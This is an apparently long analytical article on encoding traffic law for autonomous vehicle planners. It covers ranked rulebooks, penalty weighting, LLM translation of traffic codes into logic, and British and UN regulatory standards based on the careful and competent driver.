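If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two plans on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. This order doesn't forbid any plan, so the planner can always choose the least bad one.

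Censi and colleagues rank collisions that would be the car's fault above collisions caused by others, and both above crossing the line. The scores below use the speeds from the cyclist example and assume that the car spends two seconds over the line.

| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in lane | Cross the line, lane clear | Cross the line, car coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision for which the car is at fault (relative speed) | 0 | 0 | 40 m/s |
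| Collision caused by someone else (relative speed) | 6.4 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Time over the double line | 0 | 2 s | 2 s |

If the lane is clear, braking and crossing do equally well on the first rule, so the car crosses because that does better on the second. If a car is coming, the car brakes because that does better on the first rule. D'Amato and colleagues reach the same answers, but their principles are stricter because they forbid the car to come too close to the oncoming driver, even without a collision.

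Censi and colleagues tested this ranking on the planner for a Renault Zoe. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

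They say this ranking fully captures RSS. That claim seems too strong, because the rulebook needs information about who is at fault as an input, and much of RSS consists of formulas for determining fault.

Leaving some priorities open is useful for regulation. In another test, the planner had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle. A regulator could leave this choice to manufacturers, who could then add priorities, merge equally ranked rules, or add new rules at the bottom of the ranking. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference that the original rulebook settled.

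Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rarely needed rules such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion, and they think engineers should not settle the priorities that affect safety and liability. D'Amato and colleagues are more confident, and think the law has already settled these priorities.

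### Traffic laws as costs

Gerdes took a different approach in an earlier chapter with Sarah Thornton, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. They treated avoiding collisions as more absolute than obeying many traffic laws, which they preferred to write as costs. Human drivers seem to treat such laws the same way, for instance when they edge over a double yellow line to pass a slow cyclist.

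Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, links constraints to duty-based ethics and costs to the ethics of outcomes. Thornton tested different designs on an automated car that had to get past an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The planner weighed staying on the car's path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying the law.

Penalties let the planner leave its lane without a list of exceptions. But, as with following distance, a saving in time can outweigh the penalty. If crossing the line adds 50 penalty points and every second of delay adds 10, the planner will cross whenever this saves more than five seconds, even if nobody is in danger. Under Principle 2A, a saving in time can never justify breaking an explicit rule. Gerdes and Thornton admit that the thought of programming a car to bend traffic laws systematically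 is "somewhat unsettling".

An engineer could make the penalty for crossing so large that only a collision outweighs it. According to the same chapter, this works only to an extent. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) adds that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret. A strict ranking avoids tuning weights, but it is harder to compute.

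### Tests of planners with ranked rules

A planner can apply a strict ranking by solving one optimization problem per rule. It finds the plans that do best on the top rule, keeps only those, and then moves on to the next rule. Halder and colleagues found a faster method, which divides each rule's violation score into levels and packs the levels into a single binary number, with the top rule in the leading digits.

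In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions gets one binary digit, progress gets three and lane keeping gets two. A plan that overtakes and returns to its lane scores 5, a plan that stays in its lane but makes little progress scores 20, and a plan that hits something scores 48. A collision adds 32, while the other two rules together can add at most 31, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision. The method treats two violations in the same level as equal, which is a weakness because a lower-ranked rule can then decide between them. Finer levels reduce this effect.

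Researchers tested twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Avoiding collisions ranked second, after the physical limits of the car, and keeping to the schedule ranked last. Making way for an ambulance ranked above staying in the lane, so in one scenario the car left its lane to let an ambulance through and then returned.

The new method took 0.38 seconds per plan on average. Solving one problem per rule took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. A delay of 0.38 seconds is still slow for an emergency, because a car at 72 km/h covers almost 8 metres in that time. Each plan also covered only the next three seconds, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on a real car.

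*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that gives up strict priority to gain speed. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gives each tier a much larger penalty than the one below. With a time limit on its calculations, the planner typically took 28 milliseconds per plan and never more than 104. The researchers work mainly at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

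The penalty weights range from 1 to 100 million, but each is multiplied by the square of the violation, so very small violations incur little penalty. A violation of 0.001 in the top tier incurs the same penalty as a violation of 10 in the bottom one. The planner can therefore trade a little safety for a lot of efficiency, which neither a strict rulebook nor Principle 0 would allow.

The researchers ran the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was almost the same as that of the recorded human drivers. It did worse than the drivers on some of these rules, including the speed limit, where its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower. The planner had no counterpart for 12 of the 25 rules used in the evaluation, including the rules on stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks.

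The planner also logs how far it departs from each rule. It departed from the collision-avoidance condition at 2.5% of the time steps, the speed limit at 1.6%, and the route-following condition at about 17%. A log like this could help a manufacturer show a court why the car left its lane.

But the log cannot show that the ranking was lawful. This planner puts the distance to other vehicles in its lowest tier, below comfort, although the traffic code requires a reasonable following distance. A separate safety condition prevents collisions, but a planner with this ranking could still avoid uncomfortable braking by following too closely.

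### Judging necessity before and after the event

A planner has to decide within a fraction of a second whether a violation is necessary, while D'Amato and colleagues accept that the final decision lies with a judge and jury after the event. Florida's first condition makes some allowance for this, because it depends only on what the defendant reasonably believed. But the third condition requires a real threat, so the defence could fail if the sensors mistake a plastic bag for a child and the car crosses the line to avoid it. It is also unclear how a jury would decide what software "reasonably believed".

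The researchers reply that courts should judge programming decisions by the same standard of reasonableness as human conduct. This seems sensible, and courts would then consider how careful the engineers were rather than what the car believed at that moment. Florida's conditions also come from criminal law, whereas someone injured in a crash would more likely sue for negligence, where the test is already reasonable care.

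Rulebooks have the same problem, because they compare known outcomes. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, adds a measure of risk to each rule and a threshold below which the planner ignores that risk. In the main example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. There is at least a 0.1% chance that one of them will step into the road. If the car slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians think it is letting them cross.

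If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep its speed. If they don't, it should either brake to a stop or move a metre out of its lane, depending on how much deviation from the lane they tolerate. If they consider only the worst case, and accept a collision at the reduced speed but not at full speed, it should slow gently. All these answers follow from the same ranking of rules, with avoiding pedestrians first, so a ranking taken from the law is not enough to determine what a careful car should do under uncertainty.

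### Treating all collisions as equal

Florida's sixth condition requires a comparison of harms, but D'Amato and colleagues consider only whether there is a collision, not how severe it is. A planner that follows their principles is not allowed to scrape the side of an occupied car at low speed to avoid hitting a pedestrian at high speed, even though a jury might well find that scrape necessary.

The requirements are also unclear about property. In general, the planner may not bring "other actors and/or objects" into the duty of care envelope, but the requirements for imminent collisions mention only actors and road users. So an engineer cannot tell whether the car may hit an empty parked car to save a cyclist, though a planner that refused to do so would be hard to defend.

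Gerdes replies in the interview that nobody can reliably predict how other people will react or how badly an impact will injure them. A manufacturer whose car deliberately took one life to save five would probably also face significant liability. These are good reasons not to calculate whose death would be the lesser harm. They are less convincing as reasons not to distinguish a dented door from a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, because a planner could estimate that difference from speed alone. A rulebook could make this distinction by scoring the energy transferred to people and ranking property damage lower.

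### An envelope still needs numbers

D'Amato and colleagues don't give a size for the duty of care envelope, but they say it should be considerably smaller than the RSS distance, which they think exceeds what the law requires. They also warn that too large an envelope could leave the car with fewer ways to avoid a collision.

In the cyclist example, the size of the envelope can determine whether the car hits the cyclist. Suppose the oncoming car is also travelling at 72 km/h, and the two cars get 120 metres closer in the three seconds it takes to swerve out and back. If the envelope requires 20 metres to spare, the planner may cross the line when the oncoming car is more than 140 metres away. If it requires 80 metres, the oncoming car must be more than 200 metres away. With an oncoming car 170 metres away, the first planner swerves and misses the cyclist, while the second stays in its lane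 and hits the cyclist.

The researchers can fairly reply that their principles settle which duty gives way, and that every method needs someone to choose the distances. A safety margin based on RSS would be compatible with their approach, which allows any margin at least as large as the duty of care requires. But a developer cannot ensure safety just by choosing a generous distance, since the second planner had a larger margin and still hit the cyclist.

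## Having language models read the law

All the approaches so far need people to write the rules, and the Munich researchers have translated only a small part of one national code. A company operating in many states and countries would have to repeat the work for each one, and again whenever the law changed. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) call hand-written formulas labour-intensive, hard to scale and costly to maintain. They and a growing number of other researchers want large language models to do the translation.

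Some researchers have a language model write formulas in temporal logic for a person to check. Others have it write the rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, or in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and a computer can convert into Prolog. Either way, the translation can be finished before the car drives. In the most ambitious systems, software looks up the relevant provisions during the drive, and a language model is used to determine which actions they allow.

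### From a provision to a formula

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) made an early attempt at the first method in *TR2MTL*. Their prompt contained two worked examples, each splitting a rule into parts, translating the parts and combining them. They tested it on 50 rules based on the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4 translated 73% correctly with this prompt, and 44% when the examples showed only the finished formulas. Every formula from the better prompt was grammatical. Most of its mistakes were wrong logical connectives, such as "and" for "or", and the next most common were wrong predicates.

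One of their rules says that at roundabouts and junctions, a car must give way to a pedestrian crossing the street or a cyclist on its left, unless traffic sign 205 indicates otherwise. The translation takes four steps:

1. The rule applies at roundabouts and at junctions. A car is at one or the other, so the "and" in the text becomes "or" (∨) in the formula.
2. Either a pedestrian or a cyclist is enough to trigger the duty, which gives another "or".
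3. The exception goes into the premise with "not" (¬) in front of it.
4. The duty to give way follows the arrow, and G ("always") applies to the whole.

In simplified form, the result is

G( (at_roundabout ∨ at_junction) ∧ (pedestrian_crossing ∨ cyclist_on_left) ∧ ¬at_sign_205 → give_way )

Of the models tested, only the GPT models correctly used "or" as the first connective. If a model copies the "and" from the text, the premise begins with at_roundabout ∧ at_junction. A parser still accepts the formula, but if the map classes each place as either a roundabout or a junction, never both, the premise is never true. An implication with a false premise counts as true, so even a car that never gave way would comply with the rule.

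Testing the formula on recorded traffic would not reveal the error either. Esterle and colleagues treated a violation rate close to 100% as a sign of a faulty formula, but this formula would produce a rate of zero. A single invented scene would reveal the error, such as one in which a car enters a roundabout without giving way to a cyclist on its left.

The reference formula the researchers used to judge the models also seems to contain a mistake. German sign 205 is the give-way sign, yet the formula cancels the duty to give way when the car is at that sign. An answer that reproduced the mistake would have counted as correct.

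### Rules that people can read

Logical English is meant to make such mistakes easier to see. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) first used it to hand-code junction rules from the UK Highway Code. In their simulation, cars query the Prolog version of the rules to check whether they may enter a junction, and the program can output an explanation in English. Separate monitors record possible violations, and validators then check whether an exception excuses them.

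In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write the Logical English. The model splits a rule into sentences, identifies the subject, the action, the conditions and words such as "must" or "may", and fits them into sentence templates. A syntax checker returns any errors to the model for correction. In the full design, the rule must then pass tests on small scenes with known answers, a traffic simulation and an expert review.

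Their main example is Rule 175. Drivers must stop behind the line unless the light is green, but at amber they may go on if they have already crossed the line or are so close that stopping might cause a collision. The model's answer was, in essence:

- The car must stop behind the line if the light is not green.
- The car can go on if the amber light appears and it has crossed the line or is so close that stopping might cause a collision.

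Both sentences look right, but they conflict. Suppose the light turns amber when the car is two metres from the line. Amber is not green, so the first rule requires the car to stop, while the second permits it to go on. A human reader understands that the second is an exception to the first, but the program needs an explicit priority between the rules, of the kind that defeasible logic provides.

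Three reviewers assessed the model's translations of four Highway Code rules. By majority vote, they found the step-by-step reasoning sound in all four cases. They found three translations faithful to the source, but only one fully correct after the syntax check. The model identified one of two syntax errors and corrected neither. Four rules are too few to establish an error rate, but the results show that plausible reasoning can produce a faulty rule.

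Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, translated legal rules directly into Prolog. Their prompt tells GPT-4.1 to extract the parts of a rule, describe the driving scene the rule assumes, map both to logic, and then present the code with an explanation. The second stage supplies facts that legislators leave unstated, for example that a solid white line can separate traffic going in opposite directions.

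The 20 test rules come from German court decisions on solid white lines and cover varied situations. One forbids drivers from crossing the line to identify an offender whose offence caused no harm, and another concerns cargo that sticks out over the line. For the simplest rule, the Prolog code prohibits overtaking if both vehicles are in the same lane, a solid white line separates that lane from the oncoming lane, and the driver would use the oncoming lane to overtake.

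The four-stage prompt produced correct translations of 15 of the 20 rules. A prompt with 19 examples in ordinary English produced 12, and one with examples in a loose form of Logical English produced 11. The last result is surprising because the restricted English had already removed some of the ambiguity. With so few rules, though, a difference of three or four is weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

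With one prompt, the model turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left into a lane for traffic doing both. With all three prompts, it failed on a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because it lost the link between the narrow lane and the prohibition. It also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, since ordinary Prolog has no operators for time.

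### Matching provisions to traffic scenes

Jian and colleagues address a different problem, which is how to pick out from the traffic code every provision that applies to the scene in front of the car. A search for similar words can easily miss some. For example, a search about roadworks may return general speed limits instead of the special duties at a work zone.

Their system works in five steps:

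1. The researchers divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of scene.
2. They built a taxonomy of 227 tags for roads, infrastructure, temporary traffic control, weather and light, road users and digital messages. A typical tag is "Road/Intersection/T-intersection".
3. For each provision and each tag, a language model answers yes or no to whether the provision describes a scene that includes the tag. This comes to about 70,000 questions.
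4. When the car encounters a scene, the system gives it tags from the same taxonomy, including the broader categories above each tag. It retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of that provision's tags.
5. The model sorts the retrieved provisions into duties and prohibitions, using phrases such as "should" and "not allowed", and extracts the behaviour that each one requires or forbids.

The third step is the main innovation. Jian and colleagues leave the language model unchanged, but for each tag they train a short string of numbers, called an anchor, and add it to the prompt. The anchor helps the model distinguish that tag from similar ones.

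They measure the matching with recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of all correct tags that the model finds. Precision is the share of the tags it returns that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Simple prompt with retrieved definitions | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
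| Further training of the model on tagged provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| One anchor per tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

(The F1 scores differ slightly from what the formula gives for the printed figures, presumably because the researchers averaged over many cases.)

Suppose a set of provisions has 100 correct tags. At the rates in the table, the simple prompt would find about 96 of them but also return about 400 wrong ones. For instance, it often tagged provisions as being about intersections just because they mentioned traffic lights. The anchors would find about 95 correct tags and return about 30 wrong ones.

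Those 30 could still matter. The system retrieves a provision only when a scene has all of the provision's tags, so one wrong tag can prevent it from retrieving a provision that applies. The car would then be missing a duty, and nothing would indicate this. If the model instead overlooks a tag, the provision applies too widely.

To test the derived duties and prohibitions, the researchers reduced 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags, worked out the requirements for each by hand, and compared their wording with the derived versions. The F1 score for matching single words was 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternative. A simple prompt scored only 0.234 and 0.152, although the same model did well on textbook questions from the driving-licence exam.

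Jian and colleagues also attached derived requirements to maps of more than 1,500 km of road in nine robotaxi areas in China and the United States. They then used their system to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic. More than half of the driving systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally.

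These rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving, because the researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations. They report that experts confirmed all the monitor's results, but they give no figures for its accuracy. The test shows that such a system can monitor a drive in real time, which is easier than choosing what the car should do next.

### Consulting the law during the drive

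*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the car's manoeuvre. A model that can interpret images describes the scene from the car's cameras and writes a search query. The software finds relevant paragraphs in the local traffic law, driving manuals and other sources, then picks out the relevant sentences. The collection for Boston includes 12 court cases, which cover some of the case law that D'Amato and colleagues consider important. GPT-4o then judges each possible manoeuvre twice, once against mandatory rules and once against safety guidelines, and cites the rules it used. The system keeps only the manoeuvres that pass both tests.

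For example, it rejected a right turn on red in Singapore, where the law forbids it. It classed speeding up at a clear crosswalk in Boston as lawful but unsafe.

The researchers tested the system on 500 scenes from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, 360 of them written descriptions and 140 from real driving. In the hardest written cases, GPT-4o alone judged legality correctly 86% of the time. With the retrieved rules it reached 95%, and the complete system reached 99%. On the real scenes, the complete system judged legality correctly in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the city. Some of the errors came from perception, such as mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one.

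A decision took about two seconds with a full explanation and one second without. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in one second and 28 in two. This delay is acceptable for deciding whether to turn at the next junction, but too long for reacting to a cyclist who swerves. In the road test in Los Angeles, a person drove while the system ran without controlling the car.

If no manoeuvre passes both tests, the system cannot recommend any, just as with a hard constraint. It would therefore still need a ranking of duties for emergencies.

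### Tests of newer models

Jian and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which is small and inexpensive to run but much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Its poor precision with a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the best models could do. *TR2MTL* is even weaker evidence because it used GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its benchmark contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries. The easiest questions involve one rule, and the hardest involve two that conflict, one requiring an action that the other forbids. The models' accuracy fell when questions combined rules, and fell most when the rules conflicted. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of the questions correctly.

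An earlier benchmark, *DriveQA* (2025), found that models had limited knowledge of traffic rules and limited ability to reason about them. The result for conflicting rules is more troubling, because a larger collection of legal texts might not help. But *DriveCombo* tested models from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

Differences between countries cause a separate problem. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) asked nine models 5,053 questions about scenes from six countries without naming the country. On the same type of task, the open models' accuracy varied by tens of percentage points between countries. The paper attributes most of the errors to not knowing local rules rather than to misreading the image.

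Giving the models the relevant rule removed much of the gap. But accuracy fell sharply when the rule came from the wrong country or appeared within a long document covering several countries. The models tended to use whatever rule the prompt contained without checking it against the scene.

This test is harder than driving in one respect, because a real car can detect which country it is in. *DriveMCP* (2026), a framework for driver assistance, stores each jurisdiction's rules separately and switches between them when the car crosses a border, but it can still retrieve the wrong rule from that country's set.

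### Similar wording and correct law

A derived requirement can closely resemble the reference text and still be legally wrong. If the reference is "give way to traffic from the right" and the model writes "give way to traffic from the left", six of the seven words match, and the single-word F1 score is about 0.86. That is higher than the average of 0.733 that Jian and colleagues report for duties, but a car that followed the model's version would fail to give way to drivers who have priority.

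Jian and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring duties and prohibitions separately and adding two other measures. One compares pairs of neighbouring words, and the other compares meaning, so that a correct paraphrase is not penalised for its wording. On the measure of meaning, their system scored 0.590 for duties and 0.695 for prohibitions. None of these scores measures how many of the requirements a lawyer would accept.

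It would be better to test what the car does. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) places driving software in simulated scenes designed around particular traffic signs and uses automatic checkers to detect violations. A car that gave way to the wrong side would fail such a test however good its text looked. But somebody has to write the checkers, which can contain the same mistakes as any other formula. Cai and colleagues' labels, which mark each manoeuvre as lawful or unlawful, can also contain mistakes, though a lawyer could review them without knowing formal logic.

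### Thresholds that the translation leaves out

A language model can also translate a legal standard fluently without specifying what the standard requires. Zin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often produced predicates such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without defining a safe distance. They concluded that a model cannot set such thresholds by itself and needs outside sources or policy decisions.

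The German traffic code requires drivers to drive slowly enough to keep constant control of the vehicle. For the test in *TR2MTL*, the researchers replaced such vague phrases with more concrete ones, such as a speed below the maximum limit, before giving the text to the model. A car doing 100 km/h on ice could satisfy the new version while breaking the original. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well the model translated rules that people had already made precise, which is the easier part of the work.

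One defense of undefined predicates is that they at least leave the gap visible. An engineer who finds safe_distance undefined in the code can insert the RSS formula or a figure from the German courts, and a regulator can see which one the engineer chose. People who translate traffic law into rules by hand also have to choose thresholds, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for hard braking.

This reply works for formulas and Prolog, but not for a model that judges manoeuvres while the car is driving. When such a model calls a gap safe and cites the provision on following distance, it has applied a threshold that appears in neither the provision nor its answer. Developers could estimate this threshold by showing the model the same scene with gaps of 10, 20, 30 metres and so on, and noting where the answer changes. They would have to repeat this for different speeds, weather and road users, and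 after every model update.

### Certifying a system that consults the law on the road

Before approving a car, a regulator would want to know how it will behave, which is difficult if that depends on a language model's answer to a question the software composes while the car is driving. In *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking*, Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner used language models to convert Highway Code rules into structured definitions of compliant and violating behaviour. The output varied between models and could vary between runs of the same model. With a shorter prompt, the models also added rules about green lights that were not in the text, and some rules that did not necessarily come from the UK.

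They argue that all automated cars should follow traffic rules in the same way, which requires an explicit, validated version of the rules. Their automatic checks caught some errors, such as a definition that would have let a car count as compliant and violating at once. But the checks cover only syntax and structure, so they can miss a well-formed rule that misstates the law.

Developers can make the answers more repeatable. Zin and colleagues set GPT-4.1 to choose the most likely output every time, and *TR2MTL* ran each translation five times and took the majority answer. Neither method helps if the most common answer is wrong.

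Good records would help a regulator or court investigate a car's decisions. *DriveMCP* records which version of the rules the software used, and *MILD* (2026), a system that mediates between a driver and a car, can log the provisions it consulted. An investigator could then tell whether the software had an outdated speed limit or misapplied a current one. *MILD* also checks its decisions against the provisions its search found, so the check misses any provision that the search missed.

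The strongest reply is that the legal work can be done in advance. Jian and colleagues' maps already contain derived duties and prohibitions, and a manufacturer could have people review these and then keep them unchanged within each software release. A regulator could inspect them much as it would inspect hand-written formulas. The language model would save drafting work, but someone who knows the law would still have to check every provision in every jurisdiction, which would limit how far the approach could scale.

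## Judging the car against a careful and competent driver

The approaches described so far all put somebody's interpretation of careful driving into the car's software. Regulators in Britain and at the United Nations have instead left the standard in words, as legislators do for human drivers, and ask whether the car's driving meets it. A manufacturer may still use formulas, rankings or a language model inside the car, but it can't prove that the car drove with reasonable care just by showing that it followed its own formula.

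Hart's argument about open texture supports this approach, because a regulator or court can wait for the facts of a case that nobody foresaw.

An outside standard also works for software that contains no written rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a Japanese paper from October 2026 on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Japan is concerned that investigators will have trouble seeing how such a system decides or finding the cause of a crash. An examiner can still measure how closely the car follows other vehicles, even if the software contains no formula for following distance.

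### The British self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up three stages of control in Great Britain. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, authorisation determines whether it may drive itself on public roads, and a regulator monitors it afterwards.

Authorisation depends on the "self-driving test" in section 1. The maker must intend a feature of the vehicle to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so "safely and legally". The Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when considering whether a vehicle passes. The Act requires the statement's drafters to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads that are safer than they would otherwise be.

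The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed in September. In shortened form, the ten draft principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
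5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
10. take account of the territory where they operate

These principles are considerations for a minister, and an engineer could not use them as constraints in a motion planner. The fourth, for example, mentions "safe margins" but gives no distance. The principles can also conflict. A car that can miss a cyclist only by crossing a double line cannot fully satisfy both the first and the third, and neither includes an exception for the other. D'Amato and colleagues wrote their ranking to resolve this kind of conflict, while the British draft leaves it to whoever judges the car.

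### Looking for a definition

The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose four-year review led to the Act, considered three possible standards. A self-driving car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

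In a later government consultation, 56% favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Many people asked what it meant. The Department for Transport asked again in 2025 and reports that "no clear definition" emerged. Participants in six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, though they could easily describe how such a person drives.

The Department sets the standard above average driving because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. A car could therefore beat the average just by avoiding the errors that drink and distraction cause, and still handle a difficult junction worse than a careful person would.

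*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, distinguishes "careful" from "competent". A careful driver notices a risk in good time, while a competent driver handles the car very well, which shows mostly in critical situations. A driver can have one quality without the other. The survey also warns that a driver who is too careful would hold up traffic, so making a car more cautious does not always bring it closer to the standard.

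### Testing behaviour

Since it had no definition of a careful and competent driver, the Department based the draft on behaviour that an examiner can observe. It grouped the answers into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to conditions. It wrote at least one principle for each theme and added two specific to automated vehicles, one on their design limits and one on their territory.

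British driving examiners already assess people this way. The agency that runs the driving test has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the examiners' framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is more specific than the British phrase, and examiners know how to recognise that level of skill.

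The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the scheme. An examiner who sees a learner handle a few roundabouts well can assume the learner would also recognise a child in a Halloween costume, because nearly everyone who can do the first can do the second. Software that handles roundabouts well may not recognise the child, so a test of behaviour has to cover far more situations for a car than for a learner.

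Some respondents wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department decided against it. Early British deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, accident rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems collecting data. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the car on the road.

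A rough calculation supports the first of these reasons. If human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without one to be 95% confident that its car is no worse. Fifty cars driving ten hours a day would take more than 16 years to reach that total, and the manufacturer would then have evidence only that they are no worse than ordinary drivers.

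Larger fleets can produce such evidence. The Department cites research by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles in the United States without a human driver. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Because the comparison is with human drivers in general, it does not establish how often a careful driver would have avoided the crashes that remained.

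### UN Regulation No. 185

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, uses almost the same phrase. In June 2026 it adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It adopted the second on 24 June, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026).

The two texts differ mainly in legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and it is a template that each country may choose to adopt.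 NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) adds that each member is expected to start its national process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it cannot.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The text is still a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, although UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. The notice gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

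The regulation, as quoted by the Department for Transport, sets out the "general concept" that an ADS must be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech lists more specific duties, including avoiding collisions with objects that matter for safety, complying with traffic laws and handing control back to a person safely. The duty to comply with traffic laws includes the vague provisions in each country's code, such as the German requirement to keep a "sufficient" distance.

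### The safety case

Under both texts, the manufacturer has to prove its car's safety through a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. It must also have a safety management system for developing the car and monitoring it in use. An authority or assessor reviews the safety case, and the manufacturer reports on safety after the car goes on sale. According to a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

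For following distance, part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** on motorways, the car follows other vehicles at least as safely as a competent and careful driver.
- **Argument:** in a representative set of situations, it avoids every collision that such a driver would avoid.
- **Evidence:** results from simulations, a test track and public roads, plus a description of the driver used for comparison.

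A reviewer could challenge any part of this. The situations might leave out snow, the simulation might exaggerate the tyres' grip, or the driver used for comparison might be too slow to react. Such a review is more thorough than checking a distance against a table, and the authority needs experts who can find weaknesses in an argument the manufacturer may have spent years preparing.

A separate guidance document is meant to help both sides. A proposed text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* largely lets manufacturers interpret "competent and careful driver". Under this text, they should explain how they determine what such a driver would do and how they apply this, taking account of national differences. They may model a reference driver, assess behaviour as the British draft does, or combine approaches, and no approach is presumed better. Britain had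 proposed similar wording in May 2026.

The World Forum had the guidance document on its agenda for November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the Forum may adopt the document in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

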